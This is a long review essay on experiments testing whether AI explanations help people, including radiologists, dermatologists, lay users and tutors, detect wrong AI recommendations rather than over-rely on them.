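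The betting account starts from what people should do if they can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With two options, their accuracy is:

accuracy = pA + (1 − p)(1 − A)

Here p is how often they follow the AI and A is how often it is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it 70% of the time gives 60% accuracy, and always following it gives 75%. The used-car buyers overrode 30.5% of recommendations, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by always following the AI.

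This explains why agreement might be high, but not why an explanation raises it. Someone who agreed only because the AI was usually right would ignore an explanation that contained no information about correctness. They would agree more only if it convinced them that the AI was more reliable, and then the cause would again be apparent competence. This account also fits poorly with the results of Bansal and colleagues. Their participants were about as accurate as the AI, and on the review tasks they earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%. Copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, could never earn that bonus, but explanations still increased agreement with its wrong answers about beer reviews.

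The bet becomes more attractive as AI systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose checking a recommendation takes two minutes. If one in five is wrong, an overseer finds an error every 10 minutes on average, but if one in 100 is wrong, it takes 200 minutes. An explanation that cut each check to ten seconds would reduce that to about 17 minutes.

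## When an explanation lets people check the answer

A person can check an answer in ten seconds only if the explanation contains something they can test. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. They consider this more important than faithfulness for any single decision.

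### A drawn path and a blurred photograph

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. A person can then check the answer by following the line and looking for walls, instead of solving the maze themselves or trusting the AI. The line adds no information to the maze, so by the proof of Guo and colleagues it would be worthless to an ideal decision-maker. It helps real people because they can follow a route much faster than they can find one.

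Suppose an AI labels a blurred photograph of an animal "fox" and lays a heatmap over the ears. The heatmap shows the viewer which part of the picture influenced the AI, but the ears are still blurred and could belong to a small dog. To check the answer, viewers still have to identify the animal themselves.

A checkable explanation lets a person verify an answer with less effort than working it out alone. Highlighted text does this for some questions but not others. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In another, an AI wrongly labels a film review "positive" and highlights the praise in its opening lines. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, but a person has to read the rest of the review to find that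 out.

Some explanations allow only a partial check. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, but another route may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, because the person can't compare it with paths to the others. Fok and Weld expect that showing paths to all three would solve this, although the person would still have to trust that each was the shortest path to its exit. Some answers can't be checked when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. At the other extreme, a computer can check a formal proof without anyone following the steps.

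If people can check perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. They accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves:

accuracy = A + (1 − A) × h

Here A is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy alone. Fok and Weld imagine sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Someone who gets 80% right alone would reach 82%, and someone who gets 50% right would reach 55%. Spotting a flaw in an explanation usually improves accuracy by less than this, because the answer may still be right, and if it is wrong, the person still has to find the right one.

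Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This was true of only three of the other 24 results, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

The pattern is striking, but the researchers classified the studies after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. They counted written rationales for trivia answers as checkable, but not the arguments for law school questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues. A reader can test a logical argument without looking anything up, so someone who hadn't seen the results might have counted the law school arguments as checkable too.

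### What a check costs and what it is worth

Experiments with mazes tested the idea more directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and they weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. A simple version of this account is that a check is worthwhile when:

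chance that the AI is wrong × value of avoiding the error > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, a right answer earns 50 cents, and checking catches every error and leads to the right answer. Checking is then worth 10 cents on average, so someone who values their time at $12 an hour should check if it takes less than 30 seconds. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth only 0.2 cents, or 0.6 seconds of their time.

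The account may also explain why so many experiments found no benefit. Estimating the fat in a meal from a list of its ingredients takes about as much effort as estimating it from a photograph, so the list doesn't make the AI's answer easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

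In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people followed wrong recommendations about as often with the path as without it. Small mazes are easy to solve unaided, so the path saved little work. In large mazes (50 by 50), people followed wrong recommendations less often with the path, and their accuracy also appeared to rise.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the drawn path with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people who read them followed more wrong recommendations than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The researchers also made errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation.

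The 114 people in the fourth experiment followed fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a path in a medium maze than for one in a small maze.

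These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and recognising a wall takes no expertise. In the simulated sepsis ward, the explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice, so checking them would not have helped people tell the two apart, however easy it was. Most real explanations probably fall between these two cases.

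### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest result in favour of explanations in medicine comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

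One group worked without AI. The others saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third was chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
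|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow or overrule the model.

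Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning may have done better partly because they had better advice. The study reports that the AI was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Asking a language model for its reasoning can change its answer. If the two formats differed on just one case, that case could account for as much as 5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

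The researchers tested this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnoses and explanations were right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases on which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison drops the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The high scores also mean that the AI must have been right on most of the remaining cases, so the comparison can show little about whether the reasoning exposed errors.

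The most direct evidence is that step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists catch more wrong diagnoses. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone. These rates rest on few cases, since the step-by-step version was wrong on only four patients. Radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning, but its soundness seems to have made little difference. They accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses when the explanation contained a mistake and 90.8% when it didn't, perhaps because they recognised a correct diagnosis once they saw it.

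The ranked list did much more harm. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis 63% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and 80% of the time when both were wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why radiologists so often chose the first diagnosis when the right one was second.

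No format made the radiologists better than the AI, which was more accurate alone than any of the groups.

### Sending people back to the evidence

Step-by-step reasoning may be a poor way to check a scan because the reader still has to judge whether each statement about the image is true. An explanation can instead tell people where to look. Han and colleagues tried this with 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, who judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and described the signs to look for, without repeating or defending the diagnosis.

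When the AI was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds versus 4.3) and accepted the wrong answer without any recorded check less often (31.0% versus 37.5%).

The card showed people where to look, but they still had to recognise what they saw, and the extra looking did not clearly improve their decisions. People with the card correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong answers, and people without it rejected 51.2%, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. With two possible answers, 56.5% is not much better than guessing.

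In fact-checking, the evidence is text that most people can read for themselves. The 208 participants in *Show me the evidence* saw eight claims, each with a true-or-false verdict from a small language model, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Some also saw a written rationale for the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

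Almost two-thirds of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. People reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence and 52% on the AI's explanation. The explanations replaced some reading of the evidence. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

Reading less did not clearly lead to more mistakes. People used the AI's verdict when it was wrong 39.5% of the time with a rationale, 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither, and these differences could be due to chance. Across all three groups, people used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0. For the used-car buyers who saw rationales, the figure was 0.35. The tasks were very different, though, and everyone in the fact-checking experiment had access to the documents,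 so it can't show how much the documents helped. The researchers had also told participants to consider the documents reasonably reliable. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a thesis that reprints this experiment, so its results are not a second confirmation.)

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot answers with and without sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers attributed to a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each was right, gave supporting details, and included links to sources.

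Supporting details made people rely more on the answers, right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, which is the pattern the fourth premise requires. Both details and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

However, the sources were probably better than those a real chatbot would supply. *Show me the evidence* points out that Kim and colleagues had vetted the links for accurate information, and that people clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite pages that don't support their answers, and someone who never clicks the links has little way to tell.

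Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted themselves. This evidence is weaker because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. But contradictions are unusually easy to check, since the reader needs only the text.

Skilled people can also respond to the wrong features of an explanation. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI systems they could consult. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, even though coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

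### Making people think before they see the answer

People may not check an explanation even when checking is easy. In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people reviewed an AI's answers to everyday requests, such as finding earbuds or planning a trip. Each person saw one answer that broke a requirement stated in the request and one that misreported a source. Six people noticed the broken requirement, but only one noticed the factual error, which people could find only by opening the source.

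One remedy is to interrupt the habit of accepting an answer on sight. Doctors already do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions with a simulated AI. One made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's recommendation, another showed the recommendation only if they clicked for it, and the third required them to give their own answer first.

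The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its recommendation and explanation appeared immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Immediate recommendation and explanation | Forced thinking |
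|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking reduced over-reliance substantially, and the three methods did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals was also no higher than with immediate recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people agreeing less often with correct recommendations, which cancelled out the gain. Forced thinking therefore seems most useful where following a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

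People rated the forced versions as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings were again a poor guide to performance.

The benefits also depended on a personality trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of answers that identified the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among those low in it. For the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%. The low group's rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between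 people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't.

Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment also looked at the order of human and AI judgement. In a study by Gor and colleagues, trivia teams had to agree on an answer before they saw the AI's. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases, but missed the AI's right answer in 3.9%. When they started with a wrong answer and one of their two AI teammates agreed with it, the rate of missing a right AI answer rose to 64.5%. Committing to an answer first protects people's right answers, but it can also make their mistakes harder to correct.

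Doctors, however, may benefit more from seeing suggestions early. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with simulated patients in which general practitioners became more accurate when they saw diagnostic suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but gained little from seeing them afterwards. Early suggestions can widen the range of illnesses a doctor considers. An AI could list possible diagnoses at that stage and show its preferred one only after the doctor has chosen.

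What people do before they see an answer also affects how carefully they check it. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people received prepared recommendations for everyday decisions, and half first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. That half spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision the questions had covered. The questions made people feel understood but didn't require them to work out what a good answer would look like.

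## How the same explanation affects experts and lay people

Checking an explanation takes knowledge as well as effort. Someone who reads that the two halves of a mole don't match can compare them in the photograph in seconds, but also needs to know how uneven a harmless mole can be. The third premise of the protective argument is that people understand the explanation. The melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues is a useful test of this premise because they ran a second study with doctors and medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026, but the tests ran from March to September 2024 and used rationales from GPT-4V.

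### Three groups and four kinds of help

The 623 lay people had a short lesson on the ABCDE signs, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. The 153 primary care doctors, who had six years' experience on average, had a harder task. They looked at a range of skin conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. The AI was right about 79% of the time on this task, which 320 medical students also did.

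The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and a confidence score. The others added a heatmap, three similar past cases or a written rationale. GPT-4V wrote separate rationales for lay readers and for people with medical training.

When participants saw the AI's help also varied. Some answered alone, then saw the help and could revise their answer. Others answered with the help in view, then reconsidered after it was removed.

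### What the rationales did to lay people's accuracy

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people recognise cancer.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of help. The last column combines the first two for an AI that is right 10 times in 12.

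| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar past cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

For the rationale, the calculation is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. People could produce this pattern just by agreeing with the AI more often, as in the invented mole experiment.

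### The point at which a rationale stops helping

Compared with a bare recommendation, the rationale gained an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for each case, the rationale would be the better choice whenever:

4.8 × A > 6.5 × (1 − A)

Here A is the AI's accuracy. The two sides are equal when A is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, so the rationale is better only when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

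Few developers would sell an AI at this threshold, since it would be wrong 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, people would be more accurate alone than with a rationale if the AI were right less than 61% of the time, and more accurate alone than with a bare recommendation if it were right less than 63% of the time. So whenever a bare recommendation would be better than a rationale, people would do better without the AI. On average accuracy alone, the rationale would be the best choice with any AI worth using.

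The case against rationales is that some mistakes matter more than others. At the accuracy in the experiment, the rationale loses its advantage if one decision made worse by a wrong diagnosis counts as much as four improved by a correct one. That weighting is plausible when the AI calls a melanoma harmless, but much less so when it sends someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

The 58% figure is also imprecise. Neither the extra gain of 4.8 points nor the extra loss of 6.5 points is statistically significant by itself. Their sum, 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6), has better evidence behind it and measures how much more the rationale's effect depended on whether the AI was right. People who met more errors might also start to trust the AI less, which would change the effects.

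The threshold would differ for other rationales and readers. In the used-car experiment, rationales added 4.7 points when the AI was right and subtracted 2.3 when it was wrong. The break-even point there is an AI accuracy of about 33%, though the loss could easily be due to chance.

### Understanding the words but not the mole

The lay participants had just learned what asymmetry and irregular borders were, so they could follow the rationales, but it was harder for them to judge whether a rationale was true of the photograph. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often it cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, and a beginner doesn't know how much irregularity is normal.

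Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI's diagnosis was right but the dermatologists had rated the explanation poorly, a written rationale raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than a heatmap did and about 9 points more than similar past cases did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, the written rationales also weakened the connection between how confident people were and how often they were right.

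GPT-4V's instructions may have contributed to the problem. The researchers told it to list the signs it was certain of and say nothing else, so a reader would not have seen which signs were doubtful or missing. They acknowledge that this may have made the rationales sound more confident. Rationales that also gave the evidence against the diagnosis might have misled fewer people, but the experiment did not test this.

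The people who never got a case right when the AI was wrong had also been less accurate without its help, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Lead author Orson Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. That is probably true, but the comparison overstates it, because people who know less about moles are more likely to misjudge the two cases the AI got wrong even if they ignore the AI.

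### What the doctors did

The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong recommendations changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

| Kind of help | Gain in doctors' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 25.8 |
| Heatmap | 21.6 |
| Similar past cases | 21.0 |
| Written rationale | 17.7 |

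The rationale helped lay people most on average but helped doctors least. Doctors did 8.1 points worse with the rationale than with the bare recommendation, but the interval for that difference runs from −20.7 to 4.4, so the experiment does not establish that the rationale made them do worse.

Rationales did improve the doctors' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 with no AI. The improvement held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help weakened the correlation in those cases. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or refer the patient, so this better sense of their own accuracy could be valuable even if the diagnosis is no better.

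### The objection that doctors had little to lose

Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy when the AI misleads them. Lay people started at about 70%, so they could lose much more. If about half of the doctors answered alone first, and each then saw two or three wrong recommendations, that group had only around 20 right answers in total that the AI could turn wrong.

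Accuracy is also a poor measure of influence when people are usually wrong. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a Lyme disease rash as psoriasis, then switches to the AI's wrong answer, eczema. The AI has changed the diagnosis, and perhaps the treatment, but the doctor's score is still zero. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the doctors resisted wrong advice.

Medical students did the same difficult task as doctors but relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the task's difficulty doesn't fully explain the doctors' resilience. The share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (interval 0.4 to 13.0). Across both groups, it was 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

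The measure behind this reply still depends on accuracy, so it can't separate doctors who saw through the AI's error from doctors who knew more to begin with. Resistance also didn't grow steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* states that it scaled directly with clinical experience. People with 10 to 20 years' experience did clearly better than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years and those with more than 20 did not. People who scored higher on three puzzles that tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer were also more resistant, so some of the protection may come from a habit of checking.

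The doctors' caution also led them to resist a lot of correct advice, which makes it easier to resist wrong advice. The AI was right about four times in five, but even with its help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only one time in three. About 60% of their lists included the right diagnosis, so some doctors listed the AI's answer second or third. Still, a doctor who had copied the AI would have done far better on this task.

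### Who judges first

Columbia's article also reports that doctors who saw the AI's answer before forming their own became noticeably more deferential, especially when it came with a written rationale. The share of doctors who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 points higher when the rationale came first. After adjustment for the doctors' other characteristics, the difference was 12 points, with an interval from about −4 to 29, and was not statistically significant. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share by 8.4 points on average, which was also not statistically significant.

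Whether people answered alone first or saw the AI's answer first made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who answered alone first scored 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first, while doctors who answered alone first scored 2.0 points lower, but both differences could be due to chance. The preprint's abstract said that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the published version, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people's later judgements shift towards the AI's answer.

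Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their experiment supports that advice less well than the one on forced thinking does, though people in that one also rejected some correct recommendations.

### X-rays, melanomas and ultrasound scans

Other studies of trained people have given inconsistent results on who benefits from explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but with less training. The 222 doctors received diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays, and some also saw marks showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists and by 3.4 points among the radiologists.

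Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant, but that does not mean the marks helped them more. The two gains differ by 2.3 points, and the researchers' statistical model did not test that difference. The marks also seemed to help radiologists a good deal on the hardest X-ray. Because the advice was correct every time, anything that made doctors agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy. The study can show that pointing to the evidence helps people use good advice, but not whether expertise protects them from bad advice.

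Dermatologists have much more relevant knowledge than the doctors in Xu's study. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis, and later to do so again with explanations added. The explanations named the signs of melanoma that the AI had detected and marked where they were. The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

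That gain of 2.8 points is less than half a lesion per dermatologist, since one lesion is worth 6.25 points. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, but a single changed answer was enough to count as improving or getting worse. The explanations always came in the second round, so a second look at the lesions might account for some of the improvement. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors tend not to remember medical images.

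Years of experience did not predict which dermatologists gained. Experience did predict this in the 2024 experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, but there the researchers measured it by how regularly people used dermoscopy, the technique of examining skin through a magnifying instrument. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this difference in definition may explain the different results. If so, practice at the task matters more than time in the profession. The 2024 explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust without significantly improving their accuracy. Those explanations included signs that the AI had low confidence in, whereas the 2025 explanations showed only the sign with the highest confidence.

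*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* found that specialists and other doctors improved by similar amounts with an AI's help. The study asked 10 lung cancer specialists and 10 other doctors to predict whether patients' cancer would be controlled, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a SHAP ranking of the inputs. With the AI, the specialists identified 83% of the patients whose cancer was controlled, up from 68%, and the other doctors identified 90%, up from 77%. None of the doctors saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

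Averages can also hide large differences between people with similar jobs. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with an AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when the AI also showed which parts of past images the new one resembled, though the last improvement could be due to chance.

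Two of the ten participants agreed with the AI every time, with or without explanations. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the AI's estimates rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates got worse with explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, doctors' ratings did not predict how much the explanations influenced them. With only ten people, these results are tentative, including the lack of predictors.

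The sonographers were experts in ultrasound but not in this task, because they normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it and here they had to estimate it by eye. Most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's estimates, which were off by an average of 9.4 days.

### The kind of expertise that protects

A medical qualification is not enough to protect people from an AI's errors. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were all qualified to treat the patients they assessed, but a biased AI still lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. In the simulated sepsis ward, by contrast, doctors chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, and they rejected most of its unsafe recommendations.

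Being able to reach a reasonably good answer without the explanation seems to help. Someone who has their own answer notices when the AI's is different and has a reason to look again. The dermatologists' eyes settled on more points per lesion when they disagreed with the AI (22.7) than when they agreed (16.7). Someone without an answer can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and a well-written one usually does. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu similarly says that experts test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people can come to treat it as part of the evidence.

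By this standard, how many people count as experts depends on how accurate the AI is. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in which an AI diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than readers with less than three years' experience and about as accurately as those with three to ten. Only readers with more than ten years' experience were more accurate than the AI. A dermatologist with five years' experience who disagrees with such an AI has no general reason to think the AI is the one that is wrong.

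That dermatologist may still be a useful check if the dermatologist and the AI make different mistakes. In Xu's data, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were unusual or the photograph contained something unexpected. People who are less accurate than an AI can therefore catch some of its errors, but they need to know which kinds of case to trust themselves on, and none of the explanations in these experiments included that information.

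## What teachers and tutors do with explanations

Schools use AI to suggest grades, choose exercises for individual pupils and warn teachers about pupils who may fail. Like the specialist doctors who did best in the medical experiments, teachers can usually reach an answer of their own, so they seem well placed to catch the AI's mistakes. But in teaching it is often hard to tell whether anyone's answer is correct.

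### What counts as a right answer

A laboratory test can confirm a suspected melanoma, but there is no such test for whether an essay deserves 14 marks or 16. Researchers usually rely on agreement between markers, which can be low. In *Human or AI?* (2025), which compared scores for students' design work, an instructor and an AI gave the same score 20% of the time on some criteria, no better than chance. Teachers then looked at ten pieces of work, each with anonymous scores from the AI, a teaching assistant and a hybrid of the two. The teaching assistant's scores were the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for the other four.

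If the AI recommends 14 marks and the teacher gives 16, researchers can't call that under-reliance unless they know which mark is right. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) examines teaching work that has no correct answer.

A prediction that a pupil will fail can eventually be checked against the pupil's result, but the teacher's response can change that result. Suppose a system warns that a pupil will fail, the teacher arranges extra lessons, and the pupil passes. The warning may have been wrong, or the extra lessons may have prevented the failure. A teacher who sees only the final result could come to distrust a useful system.

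Researchers can avoid this problem by using the records of past students. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict the final grades of 25 students from eight facts, such as earlier marks and absences. The trainees also saw an AI's prediction, without an explanation. Those who made their own prediction first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's first. The trainees didn't learn the real grades during the experiment, so they had little besides their own predictions to judge the AI by, and their trust in it fell sharply whenever it disagreed with them.

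### Judging a tutor's praise

In the most detailed experiment on explanations in education, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI Knows Best?*) gave participants a small task with agreed answers. Participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and decided whether each message was good praise. Under the guidelines they had studied beforehand, good praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of their ability. Two senior tutors had already labelled the messages, and a learning scientist had resolved their disagreements.

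The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Each judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of AI help. The AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave its answer alone, with written reasons, with the relevant words of the message highlighted, or with both. It was right on 16 of every 20 messages. Each cell in the table gives the tutors' figure first, then the online participants'.

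| Help | Accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| AI's answer alone | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Answer and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Answer and written reasons | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
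| Answer and both | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Written reasons led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlighting did not significantly change how often they followed it in either case. Neither form of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

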